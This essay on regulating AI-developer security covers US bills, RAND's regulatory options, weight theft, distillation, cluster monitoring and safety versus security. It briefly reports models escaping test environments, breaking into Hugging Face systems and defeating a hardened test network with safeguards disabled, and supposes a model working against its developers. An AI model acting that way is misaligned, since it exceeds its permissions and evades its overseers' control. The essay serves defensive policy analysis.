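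The order provides for a voluntary framework under which frontier developers work with the government. A company that stays out breaks no law.

The government can still put pressure on developers that refuse. Later that month the Commerce Department used export law to restrict two of Anthropic's models, and the company withdrew both worldwide until the department relented. After that, developers may treat a government request as close to an order. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) go further and say in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a law requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

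*Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that in October the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Such informal pressure works faster than legislation, but it depends on who holds office and gives developers no settled standard to meet or formal way to appeal.

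### Three bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. The version introduced in July would have required developers above certain thresholds to register, publish a safety framework, report incidents and undergo yearly outside audits. According to a summary by the legislation tracker PolicyRisk, it would have applied to developers with more than $50 million in revenue, with a further threshold at $5 billion, and set civil penalties of up to $10 million for defying an emergency order. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists that version as still in committee. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

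Two more proposals appeared in the first week of December. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three proposals would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange for tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
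|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators placed inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Approval before each advanced model's release | Safety standards set by the government |
| Power to block a release | Government can block dangerous models | Government can withhold approval | Commerce secretary can block unacceptably dangerous models |
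| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Its evaluators would test models both before a company used them internally and before it sold them. Testing before internal use matters for security because a developer's most valuable model may spend months inside the company before release, and a thief can take it at any point during that time. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor.

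The bills would protect model weights less than their strength suggests. The comparison by Hashim and colleagues covers testing what models do and does not mention any duty to prevent their theft. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors' announcement of the SAFE AI Act outline, lists safety frameworks, incident reporting, transparency, civil penalties and emergency powers, but does not mention such a duty either. A regulator could perhaps write security controls into its safety standards if the final law defined "safety" broadly enough.

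The power to block a release is similarly limited. It can keep a dangerous model out of customers' hands, but it does nothing to stop the model's theft. For a developer with weak security, the power to halt training until the weights are more secure would be more useful. The SAFE AI Act might come close to granting that power, since it would let the regulator limit how fast a company's models improve or what goes into developing them.

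Another weakness of the SAFE AI Act is that most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, although the commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. If the president signed it in March 2027, those measures would begin in September 2028. If Congress does not pass the bill by early January 2027, it will lapse and a sponsor will have to reintroduce it.

### RAND's four options

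None of the three bills is mainly about security. Drawing on the older industries' regimes, the RAND study by Mitch and colleagues sets out four ways to regulate security directly, ranging from compulsory government standards to leaving companies largely alone.

Under the compulsory option, Congress would require every developer of a high-risk model to meet security standards. The regulator would be an expanded version of the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A five-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would oversee the regulator's major decisions. RAND calls this plan SAFE-AI, but it is unrelated to the SAFE AI Act.

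The government could instead set security conditions for selling AI to federal agencies, by extending the FedRAMP programme for cloud services. Models that handle personnel data would need protection at RAND's security levels SL1 to SL3, those that handle law enforcement or critical infrastructure data SL4, and those used for Secret or Top Secret work SL5. Independent assessors would test the developer, and its authorisation might last two years. The White House could start this without Congress. Agencies can now use models through approved cloud services even though the developers have not applied the full set of controls to the networks where they build the models, and the new conditions would close that gap.

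In the third plan, AI companies would form a consortium to write standards, accredit auditors and publish a register of certified models. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to accept its rulings. The electricity industry tried voluntary standards for decades and eventually asked Congress for the power to enforce them. An AI consortium would have no such power. Its heaviest penalty would be to expel a member publicly, and frequent expulsions might soon leave it with few members.

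The last option relies on self-regulation, with optional government help in selected areas. Agencies could help write standards, share intelligence, and give developers access to government red teams and staff vetting.

#### One developer under compulsory rules

Suppose a company trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens of text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, or about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. The company registers the model through a secure website, giving its type and the amount and source of the computing power used. The training run exceeds RAND's illustrative threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs for the top tier, so the company has to meet the strictest rules.

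The company first examines the weaknesses in its systems, buildings, staff practices and supply chain, then writes a security plan. Some of the plan follows exact instructions, set at about SL3. The rest explains how the company will achieve a result, such as keeping sophisticated state attackers from stealing or altering the weights. RAND sets these results at SL3 and SL4. The regulator reviews the plan and sends inspectors to check that staff follow it.

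Once the regulator has approved the plan, the company reports any serious incident within 72 hours. Every quarter it reports lesser incidents, such as failed break-ins, and how quickly its staff noticed them. Employees can report violations confidentially. A red team from the National Security Agency or CISA periodically attacks the company.

In this example, the red team discovers that one engineer, acting alone, can redirect an automatic backup and copy the weights. The regulator treats this as a critical failure and gives the company 30 days to fix it. The repair would delay the next model, so managers put it off and miss the deadline. The regulator then imposes a fine that starts at $10 million and grows by $5 million a day.

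RAND suggests capping a company's total fines at a share of its yearly revenue, such as 2 per cent. A company with yearly revenue of $5 billion would reach the $100 million cap after 18 days, and further delay would add nothing to the fine. The regulator would then need a stronger penalty. RAND would let it suspend training or deployment until the company fixed the problem, and name the company in an annual public list.

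The cap is meant to spare small companies, but it could make the fine too small to deter a young developer with a powerful model. A start-up with $50 million in revenue would pay at most $1 million, however badly it guarded its weights. That would matter little to investors who had put billions into its next training run. For such a company, the threat of suspension would have to provide nearly all the deterrence, as the threat of losing a licence does at a nuclear plant.

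### How RAND rates the options

| Option | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory government standards | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are rough judgements by Mitch and colleagues, based on how the options are designed and on experience in other industries. Elsewhere in the study, they call the burden of industry certification "moderate".

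Compulsory standards have a high security rating more because of how many developers they would cover than because of how strong an attacker they would stop. The target in RAND's example of such standards is SL3 and SL4, while its scheme for federal use would require SL5 for the most sensitive work. A developer that wanted to sell to intelligence agencies could therefore end up better protected under the federal scheme, despite that scheme's lower rating. But another developer with an equally capable model could avoid the scheme's rules by staying out of that market, and a thief could target whichever developer had weaker security.

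The high compliance rating is plausible because only a few firms develop frontier AI. Unlike HIPAA's overstretched regulator, an AI regulator could know every major developer well. It would still need money, experts, and a law that does not expire the way the chemical plant law did.

All three of RAND's formal regimes also need detailed standards. RAND expected to draw on work by NIST, whose guidance for AI developers is still unfinished. Until that guidance is ready, a regulator could borrow from RAND's security levels or the SL5 draft, but companies could fairly object to fines for breaking rules that were still changing.

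### The case for compulsory rules

The main argument for compulsory rules, as in older industries, is that a company hesitates to pay for security that its rivals can skip. RAND warns that this could start a "race to the bottom" among AI developers, which a common rule would help prevent.

In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. They argued that companies decide how far voluntary agreements go, and that neither lawmakers nor the public can tell whether developers keep their security commitments. The reviews that Anthropic has allowed METR to publish give some support to this complaint, since Anthropic decided what readers could see.

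Several large developers have asked for regulation. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, welcomed their suggestion of independent monitors inside AI companies and argued that only legislation could extend the monitoring to every company. Large developers may also have a commercial motive, because they can afford expensive rules more easily than a newcomer can. This motive doesn't make the rules wrong, but it is a reason to look closely at who would have to follow them.

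### The cost to small firms

A security programme has large fixed costs, which weigh more heavily on smaller companies. A programme costing $20 million a year would take 0.1 per cent of revenue at a company with $20 billion in revenue, but 40 per cent at one with $50 million. The smaller company might merge with a rival or stop training its own models, which would leave fewer developers, each a more attractive target.

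Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting small developers, but they need a good way to identify them. RAND's middle tier begins at 10²³ FLOPs. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10²³ FLOPs, which would put the model in that tier even though it can run on a good laptop. Its developer would need a security plan and a yearly audit. Below that tier, developers would still have to register and certify that they met the baseline controls. These requirements are hard to justify when far better models are free to download.

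Obernolte and his co-sponsors used a revenue test instead. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Representative Scott Franklin as saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way." A revenue test protects small firms well, but it could miss a well-funded laboratory that keeps a dangerous model for its own research and sells nothing.

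Computing power is a better guide to danger, but it goes out of date. If better methods continue to halve the computing power needed every eight months, matching the model in the example above would take only 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs two years later. A new model that matched it would then fall into the middle tier, which carries no duty to withstand state attackers. The lighter rules would be right if such a model were no longer worth a state's effort to steal, as might be the case by then. A regulator would have to judge this each year by looking at what models can do, and could not rely on a fixed threshold in a statute.

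### Speed and national competitiveness

Critics also doubt that any regulator can keep up. In a statement supporting the FRONTIER Act, published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of the organisation Fathom argued that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place" would fail. He prefers a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world results. Verifiers could update their tests faster than Congress can amend a law, but developers could shop around for a lenient verifier, as they could with auditors. The July version of the bill included government licensing of verifiers and conflict-of-interest rules meant to prevent this.

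Developers also complain that rules differ from state to state. The Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June, would have overridden many state laws. Bullock thought it the best federal framework yet proposed, but harmful overall because it would override those laws. The July FRONTIER Act still promised uniform national standards. All three December proposals leave stronger state laws alone. This pleases groups such as ARI but gives companies less reason to support a federal law, since it would add to their obligations without replacing any.

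Competition with China is the hardest objection to assess, because security rules could help or hurt American companies. Foreign developers would not have to follow the rules, so an American company that had to wait for inspections and code reviews might lose ground. It would also lose ground through theft, perhaps much more quickly.

Suppose American developers are eight months ahead, and that a theft of their best model would erase the whole lead. If strict rules cut the chance of such a theft in the next year from 40 per cent to 15 per cent, they save an expected two months of that lead. On these grounds, the rules are worth having only if they slow research by less than two months over the year. The answer changes if the thief could not keep up after the theft, or if American developers learn to work well under the rules after a difficult first year.

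A regulator could measure how much the rules would slow research before imposing them on everyone. It could ask a few developers to run part of their research under the proposed controls, as Anthropic has done with its isolated environments, and require them to report the slowdown. The chance of theft is harder to estimate, but intelligence agencies probably know more about it than the developers do.

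## Where do ordinary security methods stop fitting AI systems?

Any of these regimes would rely mostly on methods that security staff developed for office networks, factories and power stations. Many of these methods work just as well at an AI developer. Others depend on assumptions that don't hold for AI systems, for example that an authorized user does no harm or that a supplier can patch a flaw.

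### What carries over

Controlling who can access which files and machines matters at least as much for AI as for other systems. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta gained access to real computer systems during security tests. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. Better protection of passwords and keys would have blocked some of this access.

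Supplier checks also apply to AI systems. In December 2022, attackers hid malicious code in a component of PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building models. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft NIST publication, cites this attack as a typical danger of fast-changing AI software. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the think tank IAPS, warns that AI data centres depend on some components made in China and urges governments to find other sources.

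Guards and locked doors protect a rack of AI chips as they would any other expensive equipment. Logs of who has opened a model's files can also help staff spot unusual activity and work out where a suspicious version of the model came from.

### A stolen model cannot be recalled

Infrastructure protection mostly aims to keep a service running or restore it quickly. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) applies this approach to AI by calling for more data centres to provide spare capacity. Quick repairs reduce the harm from an interruption. If a utility halves its repair time, its customers spend half as long without power.

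Repairs do not help after a theft of model weights, because the thief takes a copy and leaves the original intact. The developer cannot disable that copy the way a bank cancels a stolen card number, because a card thief needs the bank's system to spend money, while someone with the weights can run the model without the developer.

One defense is to encrypt the weights so that a copied file is useless without the key. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked confidential computing, which keeps weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the hardware, fourth for importance. They ranked a tamper-resistant hardware module for storing weights eighth. With the weights encrypted, the developer could concentrate on protecting the key instead of terabytes of data. But a common type of encryption key is only 32 bytes long. A limit on outgoing data that would delay theft of the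 weights for months would not noticeably delay theft of the key, so the hardware must never release the key.

A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage ranked first. Deterrence works only if the thief expects to be identified and punished. If a stolen model is worth $1 billion to a foreign government that sees a 25 per cent chance of being identified, the punishment would have to cost that government more than $4 billion to deter the theft. Better investigation would allow a smaller punishment to deter theft, but it would not recover weights that had already been stolen.

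### Copying through permitted use

Access control normally checks who a user is and what that user may do. A customer who pays to ask a model questions passes both checks, even if the customer is using the answers to train a rival model, a practice called distillation. Distillation works because a model's answers contain some of the skill that produced them. Older utilities have no close equivalent, since using electricity doesn't teach a customer how to generate it.

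Guo and Tomlinson recommend that data centres hosting models log queries and answers as a first step towards detecting distillation, and use AI to screen incoming requests. A developer can also limit how much each customer may ask, but such limits are weak unless the developer knows who is behind each account.

Even a good detector will flag many honest customers. Suppose a developer has a million business accounts, 50 of which belong to companies copying its model. A detector that catches 90 per cent of the copiers and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else will flag 45 copiers and about 1,000 honest customers. Only about one in 23 flagged accounts will belong to a copier. Some of the others will belong to companies testing the model thoroughly before they buy it, and the developer would not want to drive them away by cutting off their access.

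However, distillation gives the developer more time to react than the theft of a file does. The copier has to collect many answers and usually ends up with a smaller model that imitates the original imperfectly. If the developer cuts off the copier halfway, the imitation may be worse. The developer can therefore start with mild measures, such as slowing down a suspicious account while staff investigate.

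Logging creates its own risks, because customers put medical notes, contracts and source code into their questions. A complete archive of their conversations would be a valuable target, and privacy law may restrict what the developer can keep. The developer could delete the full text after a few weeks and keep only usage statistics, but it might then miss someone copying the model slowly.

### Why training clusters are hard to monitor

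Engineers train a frontier model on tens of thousands of chips that work together as one machine. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a February 2026 gap analysis from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, compares the needs of these clusters with widely used security standards, including NIST's control catalogue, ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2. It covers data centres that one company owns and uses only for training.

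It concludes that many existing controls remain essential, but that the standards were not designed for AI training. They are a particularly bad fit for internal traffic, management networks and checkpoints.

#### Internal traffic

Companies usually watch the points where data enters or leaves their network. They also divide the inside into sections and inspect the traffic between them. In a training cluster, the chips continually exchange enormous amounts of data to combine their results. The Foundation for American Innovation found that the connections between chips have no points where security tools can inspect this data.

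Adding inspection devices would be very expensive. If 50,000 chips each sent data at 400 gigabits a second and one device could read 1,000, the developer would need 20,000 devices. The devices could also slow the whole cluster, because chips often have to wait for each other's results. The traffic is mostly long lists of numbers, so a harmful change might not look unusual.

A developer can instead watch places that carry less data, such as the cluster's exits and its storage. This could catch someone taking the weights out, but it might not catch someone altering a training run from within.

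#### Management networks

Each server contains a small controller that lets staff remotely restart the server, update its built-in software and read its temperature. Guo and Tomlinson note that the controller works independently of the server's operating system. Security software running on the server may therefore miss an intruder who is using the controller. One management network links controllers across the cluster, so a single break-in can spread widely.

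The Foundation for American Innovation recommends isolating the management network, protecting it as strictly as the company's most sensitive systems, and vetting the firms that supply the built-in software. These measures are more practical than inspecting the traffic between chips, because the management network carries much less data and few people need to use it.

#### Checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model in training. Engineers need checkpoints because hardware in the largest clusters fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to Guo and Tomlinson, and one failure can stop a run that takes weeks.

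Suppose a cluster fails six times a day. If engineers save the model every hour, they lose half an hour of work per failure on average, or three hours a day. If they save it every ten minutes, each day they lose only half an hour but create 144 copies of the model, any of which a thief could steal.

The Foundation for American Innovation found that existing standards do too little to protect checkpoints from theft or tampering. It recommends strict access controls on the systems that store them, and checks that nobody has altered the checkpoints. A developer can also delete old checkpoints so that there is less to steal. But a developer who learns that someone tampered with a training run three weeks ago will need a checkpoint from before then. Keeping a few older checkpoints encrypted and offline would be a sensible compromise.

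#### The cost of responding to an alarm

In an office, security staff can disconnect a suspicious computer at little cost. Shutting down a cluster of 50,000 chips that costs $2 per chip per hour wastes $100,000 an hour, or $4.8 million over two days. If every alarm stops the cluster for two days and only one in 50 is real, the shutdowns cost $240 million for each real intrusion, and managers would soon tell staff to ignore weak alarms.

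Accidental faults make it harder to decide whether to stop a training run. Guo and Tomlinson describe defective chips that pass the manufacturer's tests and then produce wrong results without warning, so a strange result may come from sabotage or a bad chip. The Foundation for American Innovation wants developers to agree on names for AI-specific incidents and plan their responses in advance. A plan could let staff isolate a few servers or repeat a calculation on different chips before anyone has to stop the run.

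Some of these problems already arise in supercomputers, which also link many processors through fast internal networks and for which NIST has security guidance. Guo and Tomlinson start from that guidance but still conclude that AI data centres lack established security standards of their own. The Foundation for American Innovation suggests an overlay to fill this gap. Its analysis leaves out a harder case, the data centre shared by several companies, where customers, model owners and the operator all need protection from one another.

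### Learned weaknesses have no patch

When programmers find a bug in ordinary software, they change the faulty code and release a new version. Security staff can then check which computers still need it. An AI model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, so if the model reveals confidential information or helps with a forbidden request, there is usually no faulty line to correct. The developer can train the model further, but this may leave similar weaknesses in place or change behaviour that was working well.

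Testers therefore measure how often a model fails. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's resistance to manipulation as a statistical question, unlike matching a known program to a known flaw. As an example of what training can achieve, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden hacking requests in tests of attempts to get around the model's safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

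That cuts the failure rate from 41 per cent to 8.5 per cent. But someone who made ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5 per cent chance of success, would succeed at least once 59 per cent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and a developer that notices the first few can suspend the account. Training and monitoring together can therefore give much better protection than the refusal rate alone suggests.

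The closest equivalent to a software patch is retraining the model and testing it again on earlier failures. OpenAI does this to check that GPT-6 Astra resists methods that worked in previous rounds of testing. These tests can show that an old weakness has not returned, but they cannot rule out a new one.

A regulator can require a company to install a software patch within two weeks, and an inspector can confirm that it did. For a weakness the model learned in training, the regulator would have to choose a test and set an acceptable failure rate. It would also need to keep some of the test questions secret, or the developer could train the model to pass them without fixing the wider problem.

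#### Controls outside the model

Traditional access control also depends on programs behaving predictably. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) argues that fixed permissions are not enough for AI agents, whose actions depend on what they read and which tools they use. A company might let an agent read an employee's calendar to book a restaurant. The agent could stay within its permissions and still send details of a medical appointment to the restaurant.

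Telling an agent to be discreet is a weak safeguard because it relies on the agent itself, which may fail. Tran and colleagues propose putting separate software between each agent and the outside world. This software would check every message and request against rules the agent could not change, then allow it, remove sensitive details, block it or ask the user for approval.

Fixed rules work well for clear cases, such as forbidding an agent to contact an unapproved address, but less well for deciding what an approved recipient should see. For example, a restaurant may need to know about an allergy but not about a diagnosis. Tran and colleagues propose turning expectations about what each recipient should see into checks that software can apply, but how detailed the permissions should be is still an open research question.

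#### Ordinary bugs in AI software

The programs that run a model contain ordinary bugs that their makers can patch. However, Yang and colleagues found that standard scanning tools often miss these programs because vulnerability databases lack entries for them. Some AI projects also use unusual version numbers, so scanners cannot identify outdated copies. This gap is much easier to close than a weakness the model learned in training. Yang and colleagues built a free scanner with more than 1,400 rules covering over 75 AI components.

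### Attackers improve faster than standards

Security standards take years to write and revise, which works when attackers change slowly. The federal guidance for chemical plants went more than ten years without an update, but AI models have recently become much better at hacking within months.

#### The UK test

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

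Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. A security firm helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute's head had expected Zero Energy to hold for much longer.

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
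| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models had no human help, but the conditions favoured them. The institute switched off the safeguards meant to stop the models from helping with attacks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. At a real company, staff might notice the intrusion and stop it within 15 hours.

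The test is therefore better evidence about a network's built-in defences than about a well-staffed company. The result is still worrying for compliance regimes, because Zero Energy followed many recommended practices and an inspector might have approved it. The runs were also cheap enough that RAND's $10,000 budget for an OC2 attacker would pay for 59 of them at the median cost.

Another evaluation of the same model, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, had a more reassuring result. It found that the model could exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. The two evaluations used different targets, so they do not contradict each other, but they suggest that a standard should specify what a "hardened" network has to withstand.

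#### Weaknesses in encryption

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had discovered flaws in part of the cryptography behind internet security. The flaws are mathematical, so they have always been there. The companies said the flaws were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

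Both companies had planned to move their systems to the new methods over several years. They now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems. They told the US government about the weaknesses, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

This is another sign of how quickly the technology is changing. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described AI-assisted attacks on two encryption-related methods, neither of which affected systems in use. Less than five months later, the two companies reported weaknesses in cryptography already in use.

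Many of the controls proposed for AI developers use encryption. The paired encryption devices in the SL5 draft, for instance, could both fail if they use the same weak algorithm. The joint statement does not name the affected algorithms, so other developers cannot use it to check their own systems. They can follow the government's advice to move to the new standards, but switching later will not protect encrypted data that someone has already copied.

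Regulators could require developers to be able to replace an encryption method within a set time, in case it unexpectedly stops being secure. If a rule only names an approved algorithm, companies could still be complying with it after the algorithm no longer protects them.

#### How much has to change?

Britain's NCSC does not think AI has made established security practice obsolete. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but none exploited a new kind of weakness. Organisations that neglect the basics now have less room for error. In *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), the agency's head similarly blames flaws that organisations have tolerated for too long.

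This is reassuring about the attacks seen so far, though Zero Energy suggests that the basics may not always be enough. Defenders can use AI too, and software makers have been fixing flaws at record rates. But an NCSC official warned in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers. A defender has to worry that an agent will break the systems it is supposed to protect, which matters much less to an intruder.

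A standard could keep up better if the regulator revised it in response to test results as well as on a fixed schedule. For example, when a model first defeats a network like Zero Energy, the regulator could have 30 days to find out which required controls failed and issue temporary rules. The slower public comment process could follow.

### A short record of failures

Engineers can use decades of records to estimate how often power lines fail. But the public record of serious AI security failures is very short and mixes several kinds of event, including leaked weights, an engineer's theft of trade secrets, and models that escaped their test environments.

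The absence of known thefts is weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose five developers have each gone four years without one. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, those 20 company-years are compatible with a yearly risk per developer anywhere from close to zero to about 14 per cent. At 14 per cent, the chance of at least one theft among the five in the next year would be 53 per cent.

Even this calculation assumes that the developers would have noticed every theft and that the future will resemble the past. A skilled intelligence service may leave no obvious trace, and both the attackers and the value of the models are changing quickly. An estimate based on the past four years could therefore be too low.

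Regulators can learn more by studying near misses and failed tests. After its models broke into systems at Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the intrusion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A review of the warnings staff missed can help other developers, even though it provides little evidence of how often such incidents happen. If developers used the same names for incidents, as the Foundation for American Innovation recommends, a regulator could compare their reports and look for patterns.

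### Protecting developers or securing the technology?

Some researchers complain that "AI security" has come to mean stopping foreign states from stealing frontier developers' models. Specialists in attacks on machine learning also use the term to mean making AI systems hard to manipulate. Guarding a developer's model weights against theft does little to protect a hospital if an outsider can manipulate the hospital's own AI system into revealing patients' records.

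The complaint is a fair criticism of RAND's security levels if people treat them as a measure of AI security in general. The levels measure how well a developer protects its model weights, so a company could reach SL5 with a model that is easy to manipulate. The complaint applies less well to the experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues, who ranked permissions for AI agents third in importance, ahead of both confidential computing and the secure module for weights. They ranked better methods for writing secure code with AI fifth.

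Secrecy helps a developer protect its weights and methods, but outside researchers need access to find weaknesses in how its models behave. If a government demanded special access to frontier models for security reasons, it could also give attackers another route to the weights. A similar risk arose in the 1990s, when American officials who saw strong encryption as a threat to national security wanted built-in ways to read encrypted messages. Criminals and foreign spies might also have learned to use them.

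Developers can avoid some of this conflict by letting outside researchers query a model without giving them its weights. Researchers who need to examine the model's internal workings could do so on the developer's machines, under the same limits on copying as the developer's staff.

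## Can security practice also govern how a model behaves?

A model can do harm even if nobody has stolen it or tampered with it. Engineers usually use "safety" to mean protection against accidental harm and "security" to mean protection against deliberate harm. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, illustrate the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can add a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, so that the receiver can detect accidental errors. But a forger can change the message and calculate a new checksum to match, so the sender needs cryptography and a secret key to stop forgery.

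Suppose a hospital uses a secure model to recommend drug doses. The developer has encrypted the weights and vetted its staff, and no red team has managed to steal or alter the model. But the training data came mostly from patients with healthy kidneys, and the model sometimes recommends too much of one drug for patients whose kidneys clear it slowly. If the hospital gives the drug to 10,000 people a year, 3 per cent of them have weak kidneys, and the model recommends too much for one in ten of those patients, 30 patients a year could receive an overdose even though a security audit would find nothing to fix.

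Safety and security also affect each other. Someone who breaks into a self-driving car can make it crash, and a model that treats all its input as trustworthy is easier to manipulate. Lin and colleagues separate the two fields by whether someone intended the harm, and count a model with the wrong objectives as a safety problem. That classification is awkward if the model works against its developers, because it can then look for gaps in their defences even though no person intended the harm.

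### Threats and hazards

In threat modelling, security staff list what they want to protect, who might attack it and which weaknesses an attacker could use. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), a paper for the security firm Trail of Bits, argues that this method is unsuited to measuring the harm a model could do. Threat modelling is meant to protect a system from outside threats, while safety work is meant to keep the system from harming the people and things around it. A team that starts by asking who might attack a drug-dosing model may never check whether its doses are safe for patients with kidney disease.

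Khlaaf sees the same confusion in other borrowed methods. Some researchers have proposed scoring AI harms the way security teams score software flaws, but such scores are subjective even for software. AI developers also use "red-teaming" to mean probing a chatbot for harmful answers, which Khlaaf considers closer to the stress tests engineers run at the limits of normal use.

She would start from system safety engineering, using methods such as the American military standard MIL-STD-882E. A team lists hazards, which are conditions that can lead to harm, and rates each by severity and probability. It then decides how much risk is tolerable and adds safeguards where the risk is too high.

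To keep the list manageable, Khlaaf borrows the idea of an "operational design domain" from self-driving cars, which describes the conditions in which a system should work properly. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may be unsafe on city streets or in snow. Aviation regulators similarly certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, rather than using one test for all vehicles. A hospital using this approach would have to specify which patients the dosing model was for. It might exclude people with weak kidneys, or require a kidney test before anyone accepted a recommendation.

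| | Threat modelling | Hazard analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Opening question | Who might attack the system, and how? | How could the system cause harm? |
| Likely finding for the dosing model | An intruder could alter its recommendations | It could overdose patients with weak kidneys |
| Typical safeguard | Restrict who can change the model | Restrict which patients it is used for |

Khlaaf would keep threat modelling as part of the wider safety assessment, since an attack can also be a hazard. For example, if someone poisoned the dosing model's training data so that it overdosed one particular patient, its average error rate would barely change, and a team looking only for accidents could easily miss the attack.

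The paper also acknowledges that safety methods do not transfer easily to AI. Nobody can reliably estimate how often a model will fail in new ways, so it is hard to judge whether the risk is tolerable. Engineers gain confidence in ordinary software by analysing its design, but the design of a learning system determines how it learns, not what it learns. Khlaaf's proposal also requires a separate assessment for each use. A hospital can do this for one tool, but a frontier developer would struggle to do it for a general-purpose model that customers use for thousands of tasks.

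### The security mindset

Some researchers think AI developers should adopt the way security specialists think, whatever documents they use to assess risk. Their main concern is alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (Yudkowsky, 2017) uses a password file to distinguish the two habits in its title. An ordinarily paranoid programmer imagines a thief reading the file, so he hides or encrypts it. But the computer still needs a key to decrypt the file, and a thief might steal that too. A programmer with the security mindset stores only a scrambled version of each password, which the computer can use to check a login but cannot turn back into the password. The system no longer depends on the assumption that nobody can read the file.

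Yudkowsky also explains why testing with ordinary inputs can mislead. A program that accepts one kilobyte of data has about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave, testing a billion random inputs a second would not find one before the end of the universe, but someone who understands the program might find one quickly. Any process that strongly selects for unusual results can have the same effect, even without an adversary.

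A security tester with more than 20 years' experience reaches a similar view in *Security Mindset* (2022). One client's website had the same flaw every year because the client kept blocking the tester's latest attack without fixing the cause. The tester fears that AI developers will similarly suppress examples of bad behaviour one at a time. After a decade of work, the tester had found ways to eliminate only about 80 per cent of the types of flaw in web applications. The best predictor of how many security defects an organisation had was how strongly its leaders supported security. That lesson would apply to an AI developer whatever its models are like.

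The AI researcher Quintin Pope and others reply that these intuitions mislead because training is not an adversary. A filter that blocks 99 per cent of new attacks will soon block almost none because attackers adapt to it, but a training method that gives a model good values 99 per cent of the time faces no such adaptation. Pope also points out that engineers can swap neighbouring layers of a model, or double its size, without much trouble, whereas doubling the size of a rocket's fuel tanks could make it explode. Other critics add that security specialists remember security failures and overlook the many successes.

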